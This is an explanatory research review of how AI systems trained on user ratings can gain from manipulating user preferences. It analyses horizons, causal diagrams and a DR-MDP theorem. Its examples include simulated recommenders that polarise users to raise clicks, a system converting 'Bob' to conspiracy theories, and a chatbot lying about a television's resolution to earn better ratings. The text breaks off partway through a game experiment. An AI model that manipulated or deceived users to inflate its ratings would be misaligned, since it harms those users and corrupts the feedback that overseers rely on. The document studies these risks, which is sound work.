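# Per-action and outcome-level user feedback and the manipulation of user preferences

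## What are per-action and outcome-level feedback, and what counts as manipulating preferences?

Many AI systems learn from user feedback, such as a thumbs-up under a reply or a satisfaction survey, and developers train them to earn higher ratings. Per-action feedback is a user's or overseer's rating of one action, such as a recommendation or a reply. Outcome-level feedback is a single rating of how a whole interaction or period turned out. With either kind, a system can raise its ratings by serving the user better, but it may also be able to raise them by making the user easier to please.

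*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the developer wants to train the assistant on Alice's own judgement. With per-action feedback, she rates each response, such as the suggestion of lentil soup on Monday and the refusal to order a burger on Thursday. With outcome-level feedback, she says after a month how satisfied she is overall. She will probably rate Thursday's refusal badly if she does it while she is hungry. After a month she may be glad of the refusal, but the assistant will also have had time to change her mind. In the paper's example, the assistant learned during training that soothing Alice's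 worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

### How a system learns from ratings

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. A reward is a number the system receives after an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the system collects more reward. When the rewards come from people's judgements, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often first fit a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an action, and then train the system using those predictions as rewards.

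The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the developer trains the system to choose an action. With a horizon of one step, each action is reinforced only by its own reward, and researchers call this myopic training. Many algorithms replace the sharp cut-off with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and train the system to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

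where r₀ is the reward for the present action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later ones. At γ = 0 only the present reward remains. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and at γ = 1 the distant future counts as much as the next minute.

Developers often release a version, gather ratings from its users, train the next version on those ratings, and release that. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this cycle can itself act as an optimiser. Even if each version optimises only short-term metrics, a company may keep retraining and adjusting settings in whatever direction raises its profits, and the cycle as a whole may then favour strategies that raise profits only in the long run. The first version may also have already changed the people who rate the second. The time horizon written into the training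 code can therefore understate how far ahead the whole process optimises.

### What people rate, when they rate it, and how far ahead training counts

A developer can separately choose the unit that people rate, when they rate it, and the training horizon, but arguments about feedback often conflate these choices.

Per-action and outcome-level feedback differ by degree. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and arranged the feedback in them on a scale from single actions, through segments and whole episodes, to a system's behaviour in general. The owner of a household robot could mark each movement in an app, praise the way it folded one shirt, compare today's laundry with last week's, or say that they have no complaints. With generated text, the scale runs from a single word to a finished task, so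 what counts as "one action" is partly a convention. Here it will usually mean one reply from a chatbot or one recommendation from a recommender system. Metz and colleagues also warn that when rating is optional, as with the thumbs under a chatbot's replies, a press tends to indicate a very good or very bad reaction. The lukewarm majority of users may give no feedback.

An immediate rating is given before the rater knows the consequences of what they are rating, and a hindsight rating is given after they have seen real or simulated consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this difference with a simulated shopper who asks a chatbot about, say, televisions, decides whether to buy one, and rates the service. In one arrangement the shopper rates the conversation before learning whether the purchase meets the requirement, and in the other the shopper rates the same conversation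 afterwards. Some proposals instead rely on approval, where an overseer judges how good an action seems for the future without seeing what it leads to. The overseer may consider long-term consequences but has to predict them.

The designer chooses the horizon, and the person giving feedback may know nothing about it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested how much this choice matters. They took reward models fitted to the ratings of 19 people who had each trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and reused those models at different discount factors (γ). In another task, people taught a simulated robot to reach a goal on a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. In both tasks, performance was best at low values of γ and fell sharply as γ approached 1. This happened because people gave more praise than blame. On the grid, 86.6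 per cent of trainers gave ratings that added up to a positive total around at least one circuit of moves. A system that maximises the sum of ratings does better to keep repeating that circuit than to reach the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise.

A long horizon did not always hurt performance. When Knox and Stone changed the grid task so that the robot returned to the start after reaching the goal and kept receiving rewards, performance was generally high at every γ below 1. The long horizon even had an advantage, because the trainer could convey where the goal was and let the system find a route, whereas myopic training requires the trainer to micromanage.

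Another reason to be careful about adding up ratings is that people do not seem to give them as quantities to be added. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a target, giving feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. All the workers rated the same mediocre step. Those who had previously watched the dog behave badly gave it 9.8 on average, those who had watched it do moderately well gave −18.3, and those who had watched it do very well gave −10.8. The workers were rating progress relative to what they had come to expect. If Alice does the same, she would rate a middling suggestion higher after a week of poor ones, even if what she wants from her food had not changed.

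The table combines the choices in the case of the eating assistant.

| What Alice rates | When she rates it | Horizon | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | At once, before the meal | One step (myopic) | Each suggestion, by its own rating |
| One suggestion | At once, before the meal | The whole month | Each suggestion, by its own rating plus the later ones that month |
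| One suggestion | Next morning, after the meal | One step (myopic) | Each suggestion, by her verdict once she has eaten it |
| One meal-planning conversation | As it ends, before she cooks anything | One conversation | Everything said in it, by a single score |
| The month as a whole | At the end of the month | The whole month | Every suggestion, by the same final score |

The top two rows can use the same data and differ only in the training objective. Some people dislike rating buttons because users press them too early. The design in the third row addresses that problem while still collecting ratings of single actions. The bottom row leaves less freedom, because a score that arrives at the end of the month must be credited to suggestions from the first week, which requires a long horizon. Even if a developer counts the month as a single step, the horizon is still a month long.

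### Satisfaction and checkable outcomes

"Outcome" can mean the user's own judgement of overall satisfaction, or a fact that someone else can check, such as a passed test or a television that has the resolution the buyer needed. These two kinds of outcome behave very differently under training.

Liang and colleagues recorded both satisfaction, scored from 1 to 5, and what they call true utility. True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. A shopper who bought a suitable product at twice the lowest price would score 0.5, regardless of how much they liked the chatbot. The satisfaction score is not tied to the facts of the purchase. It is an example of gameable feedback, meaning ratings that a system can raise by means that harm or mislead the person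 who gives them.

That looks like a reason to train on checkable outcomes wherever they exist. But many of the things people want from an assistant have no agreed test, and the user's own judgement is the best evidence available. In this report, outcome-level feedback therefore means a person's rating unless the text says otherwise. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) directly compares process and outcome supervision in mathematical reasoning, which is a different contrast. There, the outcome is a final answer that can be checked against the correct answer, and a change in the reader's preferences cannot make an invalid step of algebra valid.

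### Influence and manipulation

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or in how the user judges things. People's preferences also shift without any help from software, so if Alice wants something different after a month, that proves little about the assistant. Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore compare the system with a policy that does nothing at every step. They say that the system influences the user if the user's judgements develop differently than they would have under that policy. An influence incentive exists when every policy that scores best on the training objective influences the user.

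For some products, "doing nothing" is hard to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that the absence of a recommender system might mean posts in random order, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. The amount of influence one finds will depend on which of these is used for comparison.

This definition of influence covers both a good cooking lesson and a scam. To distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence, Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

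A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. It has a control incentive when it could get more reward if it could directly set some variable, such as the user's opinion. To find the control incentives that a system could act on, researchers draw the training set-up as a diagram of causes and effects and check whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's opinion, to its reward. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data or capacity to discover it, or training may settle on another policy first.

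On this account, a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has an inner life. This criterion is meant to distinguish a system that manipulates reliably from one that happens on a manipulative act while trying actions at random. One could test for intent by changing how the system's actions affect a person and seeing whether its behaviour adapts to preserve the influence. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it a definition should require.

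Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which the person knows about and agrees to, and from coercion, which the person knows about but does not agree to. It is hard to specify what the person has to know. Few users could describe how a video feed picks the next clip, let alone how its makers trained it, so requiring that knowledge would make nearly every feed covert.

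Harm is the hardest of the four to settle. Under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition again requires a view about what would have happened otherwise, as well as a view about what "better off" means. When a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise because people seldom bother to opt out. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

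Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not combine the four axes into a single definition. They expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. The incentives axis also matters most for questions about feedback, because a developer changes incentives by changing what people rate, when they rate it, or how far ahead the ratings count. A feedback scheme could still remove an incentive and leave manipulation in place, for instance if a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training text.

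### Changes that people want

Influence can be useful or wanted, so counting all of it as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, is simpler but too broad. A system that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises is meant to change what the student believes and can do. People go to therapy hoping to change their habits of thought. Users can also ask for influence directly, for example by telling a recommender system to get them interested in mathematics.

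Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that ratings alone do little to distinguish welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she is up and energised, she rates nudges at 100, even for times when she will be tired again. In another example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 beforehand and at 100 after he has come to believe them. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any objective based only on the structure of the ratings must treat them alike, although most people will feel that the trainer may have done Diana a favour and that the other system has wronged Bob. Even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have had good reason to want to be left alone.

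### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

A rating can also rise without any change in the user's preferences. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, one chatbot falsely tells a customer who needs an 8K television that two of the available sets have that resolution. The customer still wants 8K but now wrongly believes the store has it, which is enough to make an immediate rating unreliable. A speaker can also mislead without lying, for example by telling you about real recent plane crashes to keep you from flying.

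The difference matters because beliefs and preferences respond differently to evidence. The customer will learn the television's resolution when it arrives, and a rating given after that can reflect their disappointment. If the chatbot had instead persuaded the customer to stop caring about resolution, they would not be disappointed when the television arrived, and their later rating would be as high as the first.

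Alice's case could be either. Suppose the assistant soothed her by falsely saying that fast food would not make her condition worse. Then she still wants to be healthy but has chosen badly because of a false belief. A rough test is to tell her the truth and see whether she goes back to the soup. If she believes the facts and orders the burger anyway, her preferences have probably changed. Many real cases will be mixtures, since what people believe about a thing tends to affect how much they want it.

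Ratings alone do not show the result of that test. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain that current methods for learning what people want mix preferences with beliefs, moods and passing appetites. Such a method may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that someone wants a doughnut after they have said they would rather not eat one. Carroll and colleagues therefore speak of a user's "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects how the user judges an action. They think it would be strange to say that someone who has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants it has changed their preferences, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the parts of a cognitive state in practice.

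## Why does it pay to change the user when ratings are added up over time?

Suppose a system can make a user easier to please, but only through an action the user dislikes at first. The action lowers the system's score if training counts only the immediate rating. When training adds up ratings over a long period, better ratings later can outweigh the first bad one. Whether the total rises depends on how actions, opinions and ratings affect one another, and on how many later ratings count.

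### From posts to opinions to clicks

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision problem. It has a square for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the square marks something the system knows when it decides. Researchers can use the diagram to work out what a capable system would gain from controlling, even if they don't know how the system works inside.

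Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyze a system that uses a model of a user's original opinions to choose posts for them, and earns reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing people's opinions and therefore what they click on. The designers want the system to use only the direct route.

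If the system could set the user's opinions directly, it could earn extra reward, which Everitt and colleagues call the value of control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) cites an older definition, the most that a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. This value can be positive even when the system cannot influence the variable. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once, even if the program had no way to bring that about. Likewise, the post-selecting system would gain if a wizard rewrote the user's original opinions, but the system cannot change them itself because they existed before it showed the user anything.

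Carey and colleagues therefore speak of a control incentive only where the system's own decision can affect the variable. Everitt and colleagues call this narrower idea an instrumental control incentive. To test for it, keep the posts that the system would normally show, but imagine that the user has the opinions they would have formed after reading some other set of posts, d. In symbols, the system has an instrumental control incentive over opinions if, for every optimal policy, some choice of d gives

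E[clicks, with opinions as d would have made them] ≠ E[clicks]

where E stands for the expected value. The inequality means that the system's effect on opinions makes a difference to its reward, separately from its other effects.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. For the user's opinions, this means that the posts must change the opinions, and the changed opinions must change the clicks that count as reward. If either link is missing, the incentive cannot exist. Carey and colleagues think that designers can do little about the first link, since what people read will influence them. Designers have more control over which clicks count, and some of the remedies discussed later target this second link.

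The presence of both links proves less than their absence, because it shows only that the incentive would exist for some possible numerical relationships between the variables. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing a case in which every variable along the chain copies the one before it, so that the decision fixes the reward. Real opinions and clicks are not so tightly connected, and the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. Whoever draws the diagram must also already know what causes what.

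We still need a reason to think that changed opinions bring more clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, which would make it worthwhile to show posts that stir up strong emotions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two other reasons: a platform may have more content for some interests than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

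*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) includes a version of the diagram with a separate decision and reward for each step. In this version, a recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed interests affect how the user responds to the next recommendation, and that response earns the next reward. Because this chain always leads to a reward later than the one for the original recommendation, a system can gain through it only if its training counts later rewards. A system with a one-step horizon can still gain from influence in other ways, which the next section covers.

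### A model in which the user's judgement changes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, by adding the user's cognitive state, which they write as θ. The model then has two main parts:

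- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a user in cognitive state θ assigns to that action and its immediate result

The same refusal to order a burger could be worth −5 to Alice when she is hungry and 5 the next morning. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as the reward that a good current reward-learning method would infer from the judgements a person would give in state θ. They do not assume that either of Alice's numbers is her true preference.

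This notation makes their comparison with an inactive system exact. Write ξ for the sequence of cognitive states that the user passes through, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and π_noop for the policy that does nothing. A policy π influences the user if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

By definition, an influence incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences the user. If even one optimal policy leaves the user alone, there is no influence incentive, though training might still settle on a policy that influences the user.

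A system can have an influence incentive without an instrumental control incentive, or the reverse. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The user's opinions don't affect the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over them. But random actions may still change the user, and if they do, every optimal policy has influence, so there is an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects because they can also harm people. Now suppose that any attempt to influence the user would annoy them and lower later ratings, so the system does best by doing nothing. The system then has an instrumental control incentive, because its effect on the user's mood matters to its reward, but it has no influence incentive.

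Both kinds of incentive differ from intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns a system's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies stand to gain or lose.

A DR-MDP does not come with a single objective, because someone has to decide which version of the user should judge each action. Real-time reward is the simplest choice. The user judges each action as they are at that moment, and the system maximises the sum over a horizon of H steps:

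U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

This is per-action feedback with immediate ratings and a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this setup, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. A chatbot would also come close if its developer collected a thumbs up or down after each reply and trained it to maximise the total rating over a conversation.

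With real-time reward, a system's earlier actions help shape the person who judges its later ones, although the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. A system trained on the sum of these ratings has to learn how users respond to its actions, and that response includes changes in their preferences. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on social media: "The state of the world in this case is your brain".

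### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob is in either a natural or an influenced state. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. His rating of each action depends on the state he is in when the system takes it.

| Bob's state when the system acts | His rating if it shows him conspiracy theories | His rating if it does nothing |
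|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

The ratings for doing nothing come from the matching example of Diana and her AI personal trainer.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. He rates the first exposure at −100, because he is still his natural self. From then on he rates each exposure at 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

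while doing nothing throughout earns 10H.

| Steps counted (H) | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob earns a higher total rating than inaction from the third step onwards. This would also be true if Bob rated inaction at 0, though the two policies would then tie at two steps. Over three or more steps, plans that mix influence and inaction do worse than constant influence, because each step of delay replaces a rating of 100 with one of 10, and stopping after Bob is converted immediately earns −100.

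One might think that Bob simply did not object strongly enough. Let him rate the first exposure at −c, each later exposure at g, and inaction in his natural state at b, where g is greater than b. Constant influence then beats constant inaction when

−c + g(H − 1) > bH, or H > (c + g) / (g − b)

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so influence gives a higher total rating from step 3 onward. If Bob rated the first exposure at −1,000, it would do so from step 13, and at −10,000, from step 113. A stronger objection delays this point, but no fixed objection prevents it if the horizon is long enough.

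Discounting has a similar effect to a shorter horizon. If the interaction never ends and the developer uses a discount factor γ, constant influence earns −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and constant inaction earns 10/(1 − γ). With the original ratings, influence earns more whenever γ is above 0.55. Developers who want a system to plan ahead usually set γ much higher.

Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that Bob should object more strongly the longer the horizon. If he knew that the system would count a thousand later ratings, he could rate the first exposure low enough to outweigh them all. But the influenced Bob would be entitled to do the same, and could raise his own ratings until influencing him again produced the higher total. The natural Bob would then lower his rating further, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings without end.

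A defender of real-time reward could instead argue that, if the ratings are right, Bob gets far more satisfaction over ten steps as a conspiracy theorist, so perhaps the system should make him one. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument rests on two contested assumptions. The first is that satisfaction at different times can simply be added, and the second is that a rating of 100 from one version of Bob means as much as a rating of 100 from the other. They use sums themselves, but do not commit to the second assumption.

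Another of their examples makes that comparison look especially doubtful. A person in their original state rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, the same person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185. The gain comes entirely from making the person a more generous rater. People's rating scales do shift in practice; the trainers of the virtual dog, for instance, rated the same step higher when they had come to expect worse.

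This example also shows that maximising the sum of real-time rewards can go against a person's wishes in every state, even when those wishes agree. Bob's case is different because his two selves want opposite things, so any objective must side with one of them or strike a balance.

### When a long horizon guarantees the incentive

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result in Theorem 1. It applies to a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions, in which actions have predictable effects. The user starts in cognitive state θ₀ and can move only to θ₁, from which they cannot return. The user moves only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach.

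The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns if it starts from world state s and cognitive state θ and continues forever:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) of U_RT over the first h steps, divided by h

Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state of the world just after the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

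r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the user. Then, if the horizon H is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the user. Put less formally, if a changed user can be made to give even slightly better ratings on average than an unchanged user ever would, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing the user.

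The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows π. Reaching that action takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward, which makes no difference to an average over an infinite future. So the constructed policy has a long-run average more than ε above that of any policy that leaves the user unchanged, and its lead in total reward eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps. Because the model is finite, there are finitely many policies to compare, so past some horizon the constructed policy beats all those that leave the user unchanged.

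The horizon needed to make changing users worthwhile depends on how much is lost in changing them and how much ratings improve afterwards. Suppose a feed gets 0.50 clicks per post from its current users and could get 0.52 if it changed them, with a one-time loss of 5 clicks. The extra clicks would make up for that loss after 250 posts. An improvement too small to notice in a week of data could still determine which policy is best over a year.

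The theorem's assumptions exclude many realistic cases. It does not cover users who drift back or who change for reasons of their own. Bob, for example, returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops influencing him, though influence still increases his total ratings because the system can keep renewing it. The theorem also requires that the changed user give better ratings in the long run. If influence makes people distrust the system and rate it lower from then on, a long horizon can discourage influence. Its conditions concern only ratings, so a good tutor may satisfy them just as well as a system that spreads conspiracy theories.

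### What simulated recommender systems learned

These results are about the best policies, which a learning algorithm might never find. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an algorithm would find such a policy, using a recommender system for political articles and simulated users. They define user tampering as a recommender system manipulating a user's opinions through its recommendations to increase long-term engagement.

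In each run, the system made 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It received 1 point for a click and 0 otherwise. The discount factor was 0.999, so even the last recommendation kept about 97 per cent of its weight. Each of the five users had a starting probability of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, at first clicked on left-wing articles 40 per cent of the time and on the other two kinds 10 per cent of the time. The others were a moderate left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirrored the left-wing ones.

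Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule that let users change. Whenever the system showed a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. The system was given no information about the rule or the users' opinions, only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked on.

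The system learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run on left-wing and centrist articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles and collected clicks from users who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whose opinions the system could not change, mostly received centrist articles throughout.

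A rough calculation shows how the detour can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user gets an expected 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one, so a quarter of the run loses a little over 2 clicks. If the detour raised the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 40 to 75 per cent, the remaining 15 articles would get a little over 5 extra clicks.

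The system did not take the detour with the centrist, where it had nothing to gain, which helps to rule out the explanation that it was merely exploring or had learned badly. The system also used the strategy on four users it had not encountered in training, and similar policies emerged each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the system with a baseline that recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. The baseline earned a similar total. They find this worrying, because the system settled on manipulation even though a much less manipulative policy would have done about as well. Their worry seems justified, since an algorithm that maximises reward will take even a small advantage. But the baseline does not show exactly what a system could earn without influencing the user. On average,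 about three of its ten random articles came from the side opposed to a partisan user, and under the simulation's rules these polarised the user too. Some of the baseline's later clicks may have come from that polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and provably converges on the best policy. They avoided the deep-learning version that large platforms favour because it might have settled on a harmless policy that was good but not the best. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about which policy scores best on the objective than about what an industrial system would learn.

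The larger limitation is that the experimenters wrote the rule for how the users changed. A simulation can show that an ordinary algorithm will find and exploit a weakness in its users without being told about it, but not whether real people have that weakness or how large it is. The simulated users also stayed for all 30 articles whatever the system showed them, whereas real readers might leave after a run of articles they disliked, which would make the detour less worthwhile. The algorithm could also start again with fresh copies of the same five users as often as it needed. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted and call for tests with more varied users, longer runs and more realistic effects.

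Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a simulation that did not rely on polarisation. It used an existing model of how preferences shift, and simulated users chose items from lists made by a recommender system. With random recommendations, which the researchers treated as an approximation to having no recommender, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out. A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement made nearly all users' preferences converge. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to one rule, although here too the researchers chose how users would change. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

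The system with the long horizon scored 35 per cent worse than a myopic recommender run on the same users, on a measure that takes into account the preferences users would otherwise have developed. The myopic system also shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

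## Does training each action only on its own rating remove the incentive?

Under myopic training, a system gains nothing by making a user easier to please next week, because next week's ratings do not count towards today's recommendation. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, see a practical advantage in managing incentives this way, because a developer can discourage every strategy that relies on manipulating preferences without identifying them in advance.

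A one-step system would not start turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he rates his first exposure to the theories at −100. But if a friend, another website, or an earlier version of the same product has already converted him, he rates further exposure at 100, and the system keeps showing him the theories.

The system may also convert Bob by accident, because reinforcement learning involves trying out actions. Suppose the system takes the best-rated action 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent. In the model by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a single exposure converts Bob and a single step of inaction converts him back. In a large group of users like Bob, about a third would be conspiracy theorists after ten steps, and the share would eventually approach half. A system with a long horizon would convert almost everyone at the first step, so the short horizon reduces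 the harm here.

The recommender systems that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated also differed in degree. The long-horizon system earned 7.49 points of engagement per user and the myopic one 5.71, about a quarter less. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system's total fell to −0.08 and the myopic system's to 1.99. Both systems pushed users in the opposite direction from their drift under random recommendations.

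A one-step system also cannot start changes that people might welcome. A one-step AI personal trainer would never give the tired Diana her first nudge, because she rates it at −100. A one-step system would, however, start a harmful change if the user liked the first push. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. The one-step system encourages him because he approves now and the system does not count his later unhappiness.

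These results also assume that Bob rates each action by the preferences he had before it. If he rates a conspiracy theory just after reading it, he already believes it and gives it 100, while inaction would have earned 10. As Carroll and colleagues note, manipulating him is then the best policy even with a horizon of one step. The same problem can arise with chatbots. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes RLHF as a problem in which the system takes one action and receives one reward, which makes the training myopic from one reply to the next. But a single reply can run to several paragraphs, and reading them can change the user's preferences before they rate it.

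### Three effects of a longer horizon

Some researchers recommend keeping systems myopic, some have found influence incentives in one-step systems, and some have suggested lengthening the horizon to remove an incentive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to teach a user a difficult idea, or to manipulate them into a new preference, a system with a horizon of five steps cannot complete the process during training. A longer horizon can also make the gains from influence outweigh the losses, as it does with Bob from the third step onwards. But it also includes later losses in the total. If users eventually resent what the system did and rate it lower, a short horizon counts only the early gain.

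The same kind of influence can show all three effects. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon in steps | Total for inaction | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 (the user has not changed yet) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
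| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer would therefore remove the incentive by changing a 10-step horizon to either 5 or 20 steps, but would create it by shortening a 20-step horizon to 10. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the best policy at every odd horizon and no even one, though they do not expect such cases in practice. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would need to know when the gains and losses from each kind of influence arrive, and a real product may allow many kinds.

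### Clickbait and the short horizon

In another of their examples, a recommender system can show a user either real news or clickbait. Clickbait gets higher rewards at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so the user gives lower rewards from then on.

A system that maximizes only the next rating can earn less in total than one that plans further ahead. Suppose a trusting user gives 5 points for news and 8 for clickbait, but seeing clickbait once permanently disillusions the user, who then gives 2 for news and 0 for clickbait. A one-step system shows clickbait first, because 8 is more than 5, and then shows news for 2 points each. Over ten items it earns 26 points, whereas showing only news would have earned 50.

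With a horizon of two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 10 points and news followed by clickbait earns 13, so the system starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan before each item, it always puts the clickbait second, and the user never sees it. But if the interaction ends after two items, the last one is clickbait. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version. Any system with a fixed end point is in effect myopic at the final step, so a chatbot that optimised ratings over one conversation could still end it with something the user would regret.

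The one-step recommender has an influence incentive, because its best policy changes the user. It has no control incentive over the user's trust, because it would earn the same reward for the click if the user stayed trusting afterwards. Myopic training is meant to prevent influence that brings the system later rewards, whereas the user's disillusionment is a side effect. Some proposals for safer training assume that such side effects are fairly harmless, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings, including recommender systems.

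YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They warn that the same change could reward other kinds of influence. In a hypothetical feed, for example, a longer horizon might remove the incentive to show clickbait but allow the system to learn to encourage addictive habits that keep people watching. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect manipulation over long periods to be harder to detect and measure.

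### Selection among myopic systems

Even where myopic behaviour would be safe, a one-step objective may not produce it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in the data it later receives. A recommender system can cause such a shift by changing users' interests or driving some users away. If the shift would improve the system's score, the system has an incentive to cause it. The incentive is hidden if the system behaves as though it were absent, but another part of the training process may still reveal it.

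To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

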